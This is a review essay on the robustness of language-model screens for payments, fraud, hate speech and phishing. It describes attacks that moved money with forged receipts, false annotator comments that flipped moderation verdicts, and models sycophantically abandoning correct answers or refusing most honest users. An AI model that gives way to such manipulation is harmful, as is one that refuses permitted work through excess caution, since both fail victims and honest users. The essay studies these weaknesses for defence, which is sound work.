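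A study of payment agents comes closer to fraud. In a public contest in 2026, people tried to talk a simulated bank's agent into paying someone its rules did not allow. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 of their attacks to 14 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each attack had two versions, one with only the attacker's final message and one with the whole sequence. An attack counted as successful if money moved to a forbidden recipient, so the result didn't depend on a judge model.

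Three policy levels allowed payments to some recipients but not others. At those levels, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs that had no outside check. Whole sequences of messages at a single policy level produced 113 of these transfers, and 111 of those 113 came from one group of 103 attacks that used forged receipts. For most other kinds of attack, the earlier messages made no difference.

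The exception may be due more to evidence than to persistence. If the earlier messages contained the false receipt, removing them also removed the evidence the final request relied on. A model could accept such a request because it treated the receipt as real, without becoming less careful over the conversation.

The design also gives the longer version an advantage, because a model that receives several messages has several chances to send the money. Even so, most kinds of attack did no better in the longer version, though failures were so rare that a small effect would have been hard to detect. The study also tested a payment check made by Uchibeke's company, but this comparison covers the models without it.

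### Does it help to react to the replies?

Evidence on adaptation is more limited. Zhang and colleagues replaced the components of one jailbreak method, one at a time, with those of other methods. The component that wrote the messages mattered most. The two strongest methods both wrote each message after seeing the previous answer, which Zhang and colleagues think may explain their success. But these methods also planned and phrased their messages differently from the others, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the previous answer. Components that revised a failed message or decided when to retry brought moderate gains.

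The one second-round success in Owiredu-Ashley's pilot looks like adaptation. GPT-5.2 firmly refused to write a fraudulent bank message, then complied when the attacker presented the same task as security training. But the second message was also a second try, and the earlier refusal might have affected the answer. Sending the revised message to several fresh sessions would help separate these possibilities. If it worked just as often there, the attacker had found a better message, but if it worked only after the refusal, the earlier turn had changed the model's decision.

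### One message, a script and an adaptive scammer

Jiang and colleagues made the comparison for fraud, using scams from Fraud-R1. Their single-turn attack sends only the last and most elaborate message. The replay attack sends the original messages in order, for up to four rounds. The adaptive attack starts with the same message as the replay, but a program writes the rest. The program identifies the scam's goal, such as a payment or a password, and its pretext and tone, then fills in a template for the current stage. If the result no longer pursues that goal, a language model can suggest alternatives, and the program picks the one with the fewest obvious signs of fraud.

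The researchers tested three versions of the screen's prompt. The *text-only* version contains the conversation so far. The *static-graph* version adds a summary of links among the sender, the organisation, the request and details such as phone numbers and web addresses. It includes a risk score from a separate neural network trained on 256 cases. The *temporal-graph* version updates this summary after each message and shows whether the risk is rising and whether the messages follow a recurring pattern. The instructions are otherwise identical.

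The screen was either Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model with downloadable weights, or GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. Each model screened two random samples of 20 scams, so every combination of attack and prompt had 80 sessions across the two models.

Jiang and colleagues recorded the round in which the screen first refused each scam. *Early safe refusal*, or ESR@k, is the share of scams refused by the end of round k. AUSR, the area under the safe-refusal curve, is the average of ESR@1 through ESR@4. A scam counts as 1 in that average if the screen refuses it in the first round, 0.75 in the second, 0.5 in the third, 0.25 in the fourth, and 0 if it never does. *Latency* is the average round of refusal, with a penalty for scams that were never refused.

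| Attack | Prompt | ESR@1 | AUSR | Unsafe compliance | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Text-only | 0.775 | 0.847 | 7.5% | 1.61 |
| Replay | Static graph | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0% | 1.20 |
| Replay | Temporal graph | 0.950 | 0.978 | 0% | 1.09 |
| Adaptive | Text-only | 0.775 | 0.838 | 7.5% | 1.65 |
| Adaptive | Static graph | 0.925 | 0.944 | 0% | 1.23 |
| Adaptive | Temporal graph | 0.950 | 0.963 | 0% | 1.15 |

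These figures are based on the action that the screen itself announced. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the text-only answers had really identified a fraud, the success rate fell by as much as 30 points on some selections of scams. The announced action is the right measure for a screen that blocks messages automatically, but the judge's stricter standard is more relevant for one that has to explain the danger to a person.

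### Why four rounds give a higher score than one

With the text-only prompt, AUSR was 0.775 in the single-turn attack, 0.847 in the replay and 0.838 in the adaptive attack. If these scores are taken at face value, the screen resisted a long scam better than a single message. Jiang and colleagues cite the difference between the first two scores as evidence that testing over several rounds changes the results.

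The higher score follows from how AUSR is calculated. ESR@k is cumulative, because a scam refused in round one still counts as refused in round four. It therefore can't fall from one round to the next, and AUSR can't be lower than ESR@1. In both multi-round attacks, ESR@1 was 0.775, the same as the single-turn score, and the rest of the AUSR came from further opportunities to refuse.

Suppose a screen responds to every message independently, refusing 70% of the time, asking a question 20% of the time and complying 10% of the time. If it receives one message, its AUSR is 0.70. If the attacker sends another message after each question, for up to four rounds, AUSR rises to 0.82 although the screen behaves the same way each time. The share of scams that end in compliance also rises, from 10% to about 12.5%. Refusal and compliance both become more common because extra rounds leave fewer sessions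 undecided.

The argument about repeated attempts applies in reverse to this fraud test. In a typical jailbreak test, the attacker can try again after a refusal and needs only one success, so extra turns can only raise the attacker's score. The fraud test counts a single refusal as a success for the screen, so extra turns can only raise the screen's score. Neither increase shows that the model has become weaker or stronger.

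The screen refused 77.5% of scams when given only the first message and 77.5% when given only the final one, so on average the added credentials, deadlines and emotional appeals made no difference to a message judged alone. To tell whether the conversation weakened the screen, we would need to know how often it would refuse that same final message after the other three. The replay can't provide that figure for all the scams, because only those that the screen had questioned three times reached the fourth round.

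Latency adds no evidence beyond AUSR. If a scam that the screen never refuses counts as round 5, a refusal in round R contributes (5 − R)/4 to the AUSR average, so latency = 5 − 4 × AUSR. For the text-only replay, this gives 5 − 4 × 0.8469 = 1.61, which matches the reported latency, and the formula also matches the other five rows. The higher AUSR and lower latency that Jiang and colleagues report as two significant gains from graph context are therefore the same gain on two scales. AVG(k) and the success rates in Fraud-R1 are related in the same way.

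### Where the graph's advantage comes from

The gain is large. With the temporal graph, the screen refused 76 of 80 scams at the first message, compared with 62 with the text-only prompt. It never complied with a scam, while the screen with the text-only prompt complied in six sessions.

But the screen with graph context gained its lead on the opening message. In later rounds, the text-only screen narrowed the gap by refusing some of the scams it had initially questioned. Graph context made the screen quicker to refuse an opening message, but these results show no sign that it helped the screen resist a scam as it developed. The graph summaries also made the screen refuse many more honest messages, so the quicker refusals could reflect greater suspicion in general.

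Following the conversation over time also brought no clear benefit. The temporal-graph screen refused two more scams than the static-graph screen at the first message, when there was no history to follow. Refusals in later rounds raised the temporal-graph screen's score slightly more than the static-graph screen's in the replay, and slightly less in the adaptive attack.

### How little of the test was adaptive

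A session ends when the screen refuses or complies, so the adaptive attacker can write its own message only if the screen answers the first one with a question. With the text-only prompt, the screen refused the first message in 62 of the 80 sessions, so the attacker could act in at most 18. The screen complied in six of those 18 and may have done so at the first message in some or all of them, so the true number could be as low as 12. With the temporal graph, the attacker could act in at most four sessions.

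Those four sessions account for the whole difference between 0.978 in the replay and 0.963 in the adaptive attack. The gap for the text-only prompt, between 0.847 and 0.838, is similarly small. One scam that the screen refused in round two of the replay but never in the adaptive attack would be enough to produce it.

Even in these sessions, the attacker has almost nothing to adapt to. The program receives the screen's last action, which is always a question, but not the question's wording, so the attacker can't learn what aroused suspicion or which detail the screen was checking. In effect, the study compares the original script with a second script that begins the same way.

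A larger follow-up on Qwen, with 160 scams in each of two selections, suggests that the second script was no harder to resist. In one selection, the text-only AUSR was 0.763 in the replay and 0.780 in the adaptive attack. In the other, it was 0.809 and 0.822. These results are evidence about that attacker, and a person who reads the screen's questions and answers them with plausible details might do much better.

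The results from later rounds look at first like evidence that the screen weakens. In the 80 text-only replay sessions, AUSR is a share of 320 possible points, four for each scam. A score of 0.8469 is 271 points, and the 62 first-round refusals account for 248 of them. Each second-round refusal is worth three points, so the remaining 23 points allow at most seven such refusals, among at least 12 sessions that were still going. The screen therefore refused at most 58% of second messages, compared with 77.5% of first messages.

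Sorting could explain this fall even if the screen did not weaken. The screen had already refused the scams that were easiest for it to detect, so those that remained were harder from the start. To tell sorting from weakening, a tester would have to send the screen the second message of every scam, both with and without the first.

Researchers have shown that repeated attempts can greatly increase an attacker's success and that an earlier turn can change the answer to an identical later request, but not that fraud screens generally become weaker with each message. The test by Jiang and colleagues can't show whether they do, because it ends the session once the screen refuses the scammer. In the 62 text-only sessions that ended at the first message, a real scammer could have protested, supplied a forged document or come back the next day with a different story.

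## Can a correct verdict be argued away?

The fraud test by Jiang and colleagues stopped at the first refusal, but many people who disagree with a screen will argue with it. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a dishonest argument succeeds against models that screen for hate speech rather than fraud. After a model judged a post, the researchers sent it a comment in favour of the wrong label and asked it to judge again.

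### One post, two verdicts

The posts came from two public collections that people had already labelled, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC). A model first labels a post as hateful or normal. It then receives the post again, with its first label and the false comment, and labels the post again. It must answer in one word each time, so it cannot write out its reasoning.

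Lu and colleagues attributed every comment to a trained human annotator. They used four kinds:

- **Bare contradiction:** the annotator's label, with no reason.
- **Shifted rule:** a broader or narrower definition of hate speech that favours the wrong label.
- **False explanation:** a misleading reading of this particular post.
- **Rule plus explanation:** both of these together.

Linguists wrote the rules and GPT-5.1 wrote the explanations, which people then checked for plausibility. The table shows each model's accuracy on SBIC before any comment and after the kind of comment that lowered it the most. That was the shifted rule alone for Gemini 2.5, and the rule plus explanation for the others.

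| Model | All posts | Hateful posts | Normal posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.88% → 63.37% | 77.66% → 56.14% | 90.11% → 70.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.75% → 43.68% | 89.28% → 53.75% | 80.22% → 33.61% |
| Claude 4.5 | 85.62% → 37.64% | 82.51% → 34.07% | 88.74% → 41.21% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.25% → 45.05% | 65.02% → 59.80% | 91.48% → 30.31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.87% → 22.25% | 85.16% → 38.10% | 66.58% → 6.41% |
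| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.99% → 4.17% | 75.09% → 0.82% | 70.88% → 7.51% |

Hateful and normal posts count equally in the overall figure, so a program that labelled everything hateful would score 50%. After the false comments, only GPT-5.1 scored above 50%.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 were almost equally accurate at first, but after the comments GPT-5.1 lost about a quarter of its accuracy and Gemini lost nearly half. A model's accuracy on undisputed posts is therefore a poor predictor of how it handles a dispute. Size did not help either. Among three versions of Qwen3.5, the largest was the most accurate before the comments, at 78.80%, and the least accurate afterwards, at 19.64%. The smallest still scored 42.58%, but mainly because it labelled almost everything hateful, getting only 5% of the normal posts right.

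Some models abandoned correct verdicts without being given a reason. A bare contradiction lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by only about three points but halved Claude 4.5's, to 41.80%. Claude 4.5 did slightly better, at 49.13%, when the contradiction came with a false explanation, perhaps because the explanation gave it something to reject.

Not every reversal is a clear mistake. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disagreed on one case in seven. One IHC post, labeled normal in the collection, contains the words "still a white supremacist" but leaves it unclear whom the writer means or whether the writer approves. GPT-5.1 also labeled it normal at first, then reversed its verdict after an explanation that treated the post as propaganda. A careful moderator might also have hesitated.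 But such ambiguity can't explain why Llama reversed nearly all its correct verdicts.

### Getting a harmless post condemned

Lu and colleagues use *whitewashing* for arguments that get a screening model to pass hateful content, and *smearing* for arguments that get it to flag harmless content. Smearing often worked better. On IHC, the four models in the main experiment lost an average of 69.7% of their accuracy on normal posts when given the rule plus explanation, compared with 23.1% on hateful ones.

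One of the harmless posts repeated a remark that Donald Trump had missed the briefing on the Klan and Nazis "always being bad". Gemini 2.5 labelled it normal until a comment broadened the definition of hate speech, and then labelled it hateful. On SBIC, the broadened definition raised Gemini's false-alarm rate from about 20% to 66%. Someone could exploit this weakness to silence critics of the Klan, and a safety test that counted only missed hate speech would not detect the problem.

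The models' instructions may explain part of the difference, because they define hate speech as either explicit or implicit. The smearing rule, which counts stereotypes and coded mockery as hate speech, fits that definition, while the whitewashing rule, which counts only clear and intentional attacks, contradicts it. But for Gemini 2.5, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B, smearing was also easier than whitewashing with a bare contradiction that gave no rule.

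Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern. After a bare contradiction, it lost 83% of its accuracy on hateful SBIC posts and 50% on normal ones. GPT-5.1 was slightly easier to persuade that hateful posts were normal on SBIC, but much easier to persuade that normal posts were hateful on IHC. Even for a single model, then, which error is easier to induce can depend on the posts.

These attacks require access to the channel that carries reviewers' comments. A dishonest reviewer has that access, and an outsider might too if a platform passes users' complaints to the model as though they were expert opinions. Lu and colleagues did not test a user who argues openly on their own behalf.

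### A second argument, or only a second request?

Lu and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B judge the posts a third time. A model that had first received a shifted rule now received a false explanation, and vice versa. As a control, the researchers sent a neutral follow-up that asked the model to reconsider without arguing for either label.

A second argument lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by a further 18.3% on average. The neutral request used as a control lowered it by 9% to 14% alone, so the second argument may have caused only half or less of the further decline.

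The second argument lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by a further 30.2% on average, compared with 0.4% to 5.5% for the neutral request. Lu and colleagues suggest that the neutral request did little because the model had less accuracy left to lose, but it had enough left for the second argument to cause a much larger drop.

It is unclear why a neutral request hurt GPT-5.1's performance. The false comment was still in the conversation, so it could have influenced the model again. GPT-5.1 might also have treated the request to reconsider as a hint that its latest answer was wrong. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to send the neutral request to a model that had never received a false comment.

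Another experiment suggests that a second chance to answer does not necessarily make a model change its answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it a chance to change its answer. When the model could see its first choice and received no advice, it never changed. However, that message only allowed a change, while the follow-up from Lu and colleagues asked the model to reconsider.

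### Why models give way

Models can give too much weight to disagreement itself. In the same experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that an adviser with a known accuracy had chosen the other latitude. Suppose a model's confidence in its answer is 75%, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model was right falls to (0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7), or about 56%. The model should lower its confidence but keep its answer.

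Opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have when the model could not see its first answer, and twice as much when it could. In the example, a fall 2.6 times the correct size would leave the model only 26% sure, so it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma had almost exactly the right effect, so the model was not simply deferring to advisers.

How a counterargument is presented also affects whether a model accepts it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models the same counterargument either as a user's reply or beside the model's own answer for comparison. Seven of the eight accepted it more often as a reply. GPT-4.1 gave up a correct answer in 23.5% of cases when the argument came as a reply and 13.4% when it compared the two.

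A blunt assertion of the wrong answer, with no reasoning, made the models abandon 75.7% of their correct answers on average, compared with 45.2% for a full argument. When a more formal message gave the same answer without reasoning but asked the model to weigh it against its earlier analysis, the models abandoned 16.4%. But the formal wording also cut the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 92.9% to 31.7%, so it made them much less likely to change their answers but no better at telling good challenges from bad ones.

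In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions and found that invented citations were the most likely to turn right answers into wrong ones. In 78.5% of cases, a model that had changed its answer kept the new one as the argument continued.

Researchers often attribute this behaviour, which they call *sycophancy*, to training on human ratings, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models at each stage of training and found that sycophancy was largely in place before the training on human ratings. For rebuttals to factual answers, the later stages reduced it in two of the three families.

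In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a tendency to please the user explains less of why models give way than many researchers suppose. They tested two versions each of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5. A false claim from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, swayed these models far more often than the same claim presented as the user's own belief. Whether the models expected the user to see the answer made little difference. On this view, a model gives way because it treats a claim in its prompt as evidence and sometimes gives it too much weight.

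This fits the hate speech experiment, in which the false comments were presented as an annotator's. Deferring to a real annotator can be reasonable. If a model's label has an 84% chance of being right, and an annotator who is right 90% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule gives the model's label only a 37% chance of being right, assuming that their errors are independent. The model should then switch labels. The comment alone doesn't reveal that the annotator doesn't exist.

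Part of the weakness therefore lies in any system that lets someone pose as an annotator. If the platform checked who wrote each comment, it could block impostors without making the model ignore genuine reviewers. A dishonest or careless reviewer with a real account would still pass the check.

### Defences that push the verdict back

Lu and colleagues tried to protect Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B by placing a supporting comment before the false one. This comment also came from a supposed annotator and gave a rule and an explanation supporting the model's first label. The table compares the models' accuracy after they saw the false rule and explanation, with and without the supporting comment.

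| Model and collection | Hateful posts | Normal posts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SBIC | 38.10% → 99.82% | 6.41% → 7.60% |
| Qwen3-8B, IHC | 57.04% → 99.92% | 2.02% → 3.07% |
| Gemma4-E4B, SBIC | 64.19% → 98.72% | 30.40% → 24.18% |
| Gemma4-E4B, IHC | 72.73% → 99.19% | 15.53% → 11.81% |

With the supporting comment in place, every post came with one argument for each label, and the models labelled nearly every post "hateful". Overall accuracy rose by 11 to 31 points, but Qwen3-8B still reached only 53.71% on SBIC and 51.50% on IHC, hardly better than the 50% it would get by labelling everything hateful. The defence shifted the verdict towards "hateful", much as a lower threshold would, and did not restore the model's ability to tell hateful posts from others.

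Kim and Khashabi got better results by having models compare two opposing arguments. But their questions had definite answers, whereas the annotators in the hate speech experiment disagreed about what counts as hateful. If it is unclear which definition applies, a model may choose the label that seems safer.

The experiment also gave this defence an advantage that no real screen has. The researchers knew the correct labels and tested the defence on verdicts the model had got right, so the supporting comment always backed the correct label. A platform that automatically defended its screen's first verdict would defend incorrect verdicts too.

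In another defence, the researchers waited until the false comment had taken effect, then told the model to set aside the annotator's opinion and judge the post afresh. On SBIC, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 6.41% to 46.98% on normal posts and from 38.10% to 41.58% on hateful posts. The gain was real, since both figures rose, but overall accuracy was still only 44.28%, compared with 75.87% before the false comment. Gemma4-E4B gained only about two points.

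Removing the comment would work better than telling the model to ignore it. The researchers set the models to always choose the most probable answer, so a new session with only the post should reproduce the first verdict. That would defeat the attack completely but also make every honest appeal useless.

### A screen that cannot be put right

Users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People choose which decisions to appeal, so 30% is not an estimate of the error rate across all decisions. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that appeals can establish a minimum amount of error but are a poor guide to the total. Even as a minimum, nearly 50 million reversals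 are a strong reason to keep a screen's verdicts open to correction.

Courts face the same problem. A judge has to be "persuadable, but not unduly so", as *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) puts it in a discussion of models as legal decision-makers. To find out whether a screen meets this standard, researchers have to test it with both good and bad arguments.

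Lu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B with the same kinds of comment, this time in favour of the correct label. These comments raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SBIC from 75.87% to as much as 97.25%. The next table shows the share of verdicts that changed, calculated from the results for the rule plus explanation on the assumption that a comment has no effect when it agrees with the model's first label.

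| Model and collection | Right verdicts overturned by false comments | Wrong verdicts corrected by true comments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SBIC | 71% | 89% |
| Gemma4-E4B, SBIC | 42% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, IHC | 54% | 69% |
| Gemma4-E4B, IHC | 41% | 52% |

True comments succeeded more often in all four cases. The models may have distinguished better arguments from worse ones, or they may have had lower confidence in their wrong verdicts, which made those verdicts easier to change. Either way, letting comments change a verdict exposes the models to attackers but also lets reviewers correct most of the mistakes.

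Whether this openness helps overall depends on which verdicts people challenge. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule for the case where every answer is challenged. If the model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, the challenges raise accuracy only when first-round accuracy is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-8B on SBIC, that limit is 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.71), or about 56%. The model starts at 76%, so challenging every verdict would lower its accuracy.

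Real reviewers can be more selective about which verdicts they comment on. In 1,000 posts, Qwen3-8B would get about 759 right and 241 wrong. True comments on all 241 mistakes would fix about 214 of them, while false comments on all 759 correct verdicts would overturn about 536. If honest reviewers caught every mistake, comments would improve the screen's overall accuracy as long as false ones reached fewer than about 40% of the correct verdicts.

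More room to reason may also help a screen accept corrections. Lee asked models multiple-choice questions, then told them their answer seemed wrong without saying why. When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens in reply, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. The hate speech experiment used one-word answers, which rule out any such benefit. However, longer replies did not make Qwen3-4B any better at defending its right answers.

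Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, looks like the most successful defence in the hate speech experiment. Lu and colleagues trained three open models on posts with reviewers' comments. Before training, the false rule plus explanation cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SBIC from 76.01% to 22.25%. After training, accuracy fell only from 87.59% to 84.57%. The other two models improved by similar or larger amounts.

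But the researchers tested the fine-tuned models only with false comments, which a model could resist whether it had learned to judge comments well or to ignore them all. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B still got about one SBIC post in eight wrong before any comment. If it had learned to ignore all comments, nobody could correct those verdicts by explaining the mistake.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less willing to accept good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained open models to keep correct answers under pressure, then checked whether they still corrected wrong answers when given evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, the trained Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also accepted good evidence 49 to 54 points less often.

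*Steering*, which directly adjusts a model's internal activity, can have the same side effect. In one test, Lee used it to stop Qwen3-4B from ever wrongly backing down, but the model's rate of self-correction also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3 8B away from sycophancy also made it agree less often with true statements, although the method had passed a test that measured only the intended effect.

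The pattern also appears in newer models that nobody has specially trained or steered for these experiments. Shapira and colleagues had a user suggest answers that conflicted with the model's own, half of them correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of these suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When a credible source made the suggestions instead, Opus 5 adopted only 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Opus 5 often refused to change its answer even when the source was right. A moderation team that chose Opus 5 for its firmness might find that it also resists correction when a reviewer points out a genuine mistake.

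Firmness and openness do not always conflict, however. Ma and colleagues also trained models on both skills together, using examples of empty pressure and real evidence. On a set of questions about little-known people and things, Llama 3.1 8B then gave in to pressure 46.9 points less often and accepted good evidence 13.5 points more often. It improved in both respects on three of the four question sets, but Qwen3-8B did so on only one. Lu and colleagues could check whether their fine-tuned screens have kept both skills by sending them the true comments from their correction experiment.

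## What does earlier refusal cost honest users, and why?

A model that accepts corrections can reverse some mistaken refusals, but only after it has turned an honest person away. Jiang and colleagues found that graph context made their fraud screens refuse scams sooner, but also made them refuse most honest people.

### Eighty honest conversations

Jiang and colleagues generated the honest messages as harmless substitutes for the scams, using the role background of each test case, rather than taking them from real mail. In a later experiment they told the screen not to reject routine status updates, so many of the honest messages were probably routine updates. These should be easier to clear than a bank's genuine warning about a blocked card.

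Each prompt again had 80 sessions across the two models. The table gives the results of the replay version, which followed the same rules as the replay with scams.

| Prompt | Refused at the first message | Refused by the end | Passed | Still being questioned at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 21.25% | 36.25% | 35.00% | 28.75% |
| Static graph | 71.25% | 88.75% | 8.75% | 2.50% |
| Temporal graph | 53.75% | 83.75% | 10.00% | 6.25% |

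Even the text-only screen passed barely a third of honest users' sessions, and in more than a quarter it was still asking questions when the messages ran out. With graph context, at most one honest session in ten passed. The increase in final refusals is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval is 26% to 46% with the text-only prompt and 75% to 91% with the temporal graph.

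### The price of one more caught fraud

The test had equal numbers of scams and honest sessions, but real traffic is mostly honest. Suppose a screen handles 10,000 sessions, of which 100, or 1%, are fraudulent. (The 1% is only an illustration, and many services would see less.) At the first message, the text-only screen would refuse 77.5 of the frauds and about 2,104 of the 9,900 honest sessions. The temporal-graph screen would refuse 95 frauds and about 5,321 honest sessions. That is 17.5 more frauds and about 3,218 more honest sessions, or about 184 honest sessions for each extra fraud.

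That trade-off makes sense only if one missed fraud is worse than 184 wrongful refusals. That might be true for a bank about to transfer someone's life savings, but is unlikely to be for a marketplace that passes on messages about second-hand bicycles.

The number of extra honest sessions refused for each extra fraud caught depends heavily on p, the share of sessions that are fraudulent. The temporal graph raises the false-alarm rate by 32.5 percentage points and the share of frauds caught by 17.5 points, so the number is 0.325(1 − p) / (0.175p). It is 1.9 when half the sessions are fraudulent, as in the test, and about 1,855 when 0.1% are.

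The comparison is even less favourable to the graph over whole sessions. When the text-only screen failed to refuse a scam at once, it often only asked a question, which did not transfer any money. It complied with 7.5% of the scams and the temporal-graph screen with none, so in the example the graph would prevent 7.5 frauds. It would also raise the share of honest sessions refused by the end by 47.5 points, or about 4,700 people. That is about 627 honest people refused for each fraud prevented.

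### Stricter, or more discerning?

Under some assumptions, a single pair of error rates can show whether a change made a screen better at telling fraud from honest messages. The method comes from signal-detection theory, which models a decision as a comparison between the amount of evidence and a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models choose to act, defines *sensitivity* (d′) as the distance between the typical amounts of evidence in the two kinds of case, in units of their spread. It defines the *criterion* (c) as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two amounts.

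If H is the share of frauds refused and F is the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A screen that refuses honest and fraudulent messages equally often has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the screen is biased towards refusal.

For the text-only screen's first decisions, z(0.775) is 0.755 and z(0.2125) is −0.798, so d′ is 1.55.

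| Prompt | Scams refused at the first message | Honest sessions refused at the first message | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 77.5% | 21.25% | 1.55 | 0.02 |
| Static graph | 92.5% | 71.25% | 0.88 | −1.00 |
| Temporal graph | 95.0% | 53.75% | 1.55 | −0.87 |

On these figures, the temporal graph made the screen much stricter but no better at telling the two kinds of message apart. Lowering the threshold of a text-only screen would have had about the same effect, without a neural network or a summary of links. The static graph seems to have made the screen worse at telling them apart.

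The two d′ values are both 1.55 partly by luck. With 80 scams and 80 honest sessions per prompt, their difference is uncertain by about 0.7 in either direction, so the temporal graph might have helped or hurt somewhat. The figures also pool two models that may have had different thresholds. The formula assumes that the evidence varies equally for scams and for honest messages. If it doesn't, moving the threshold alone can change d′. Researchers could avoid that assumption by having the screen report a score and trying many thresholds.

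Other work suggests that changing the prompt usually affects a model's threshold for refusing (c) more than its skill at telling unsafe requests from safe ones (d′). In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the same safe and unsafe requests under many system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). Depending on the prompt, the model was instructed to answer directly where possible, to refuse anything that might enable harm, to clarify, or to weigh the evidence. Switching from the answering prompts to the refusal prompts made all 13 models readier to refuse and lowered the average c from 0.553 to 0.302. For a model with a typical d′ of 2.4, that shift would raise the share of unsafe requests refused from about 74% to 82%, and the share of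 safe requests refused from 4% to nearly 7%.

More detailed instructions had the same effect. When Gupta and Tanwisuth replaced a vague instruction with explicit conditions and a rule for doubtful cases, c fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. A company that writes a more detailed prompt for its screen may therefore get more refusals without getting better at telling fraud from honest messages. The evidence is weaker for the newest commercial models, which the researchers tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. A small language model graded the answers, and a human rater agreed with its final labels on 68.6% of a sample. The study also used requests to a chatbot, not messages to a fraud screen.

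### When the prompt tells the model where to look

Email screening is a closer comparison. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026), 11 models each screened 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 honest ones, blocking each email or letting it through. A language model wrote the honest emails, which contained no urgent language or requests to verify an account, so they were easier to recognize as honest than much real mail. The table gives the average results for four of the system prompts tested.

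| System prompt | Phishing let through | Honest email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

Telling the models to put security first cut missed phishing to 7% but made them block more than half of the honest mail. Telling them to put efficiency first made them miss more phishing and block more honest mail than minimal instructions did, so a permissive prompt does not necessarily help honest senders.

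Litvak then tried prompts that told the models what to check, chiefly whether the sender's address and the links in the email belonged to the same internet domain. With these instructions, GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the honest mail, for a d′ of 3.3. Under the security-first prompt, it had caught slightly more phishing but blocked over 80% of the honest mail. Telling the model to check domains did more than move its threshold for blocking mail, because it directed the model to a feature that separated phishing from honest mail.

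The feature worked so well because the sender and the links shared a domain in 98.4% of the test set's honest emails. Ordinary mail often breaks that pattern, for example when a colleague sends a link to a Google document or a Zoom call. On 100 extra honest emails with mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%. If all the honest mail were like this, GPT-4o-mini's d′ would fall from 3.3 to about 0.9. Phishers can also exploit the rule by registering a domain and using it for both the address and the link. GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of such emails.

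d′ therefore depends on both the screen and the set of cases. The same screen can be excellent for a shop that sends receipts from its own domain and nearly useless for a freelancer who works through other companies' tools.

To rank the prompts, Litvak proposes a score that he calls Safetility, which falls steeply once the false-alarm rate passes 10%:

Safetility = (share of phishing caught)² / (1 + (false-alarm rate / 0.10)⁵).

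A screen that catches 90% of phishing scores 79% if its false-alarm rate is 5%, but only 2.5% if the rate is 20%. A program that blocks everything scores almost nothing, so this scoring is an improvement on fraud tests that such a program would win. But the 10% limit on false alarms is generous. If 1% of mail were phishing, a screen that caught all of it with a 10% false-alarm rate would still block about ten honest emails for each fraudulent one.

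### False alarms accumulate

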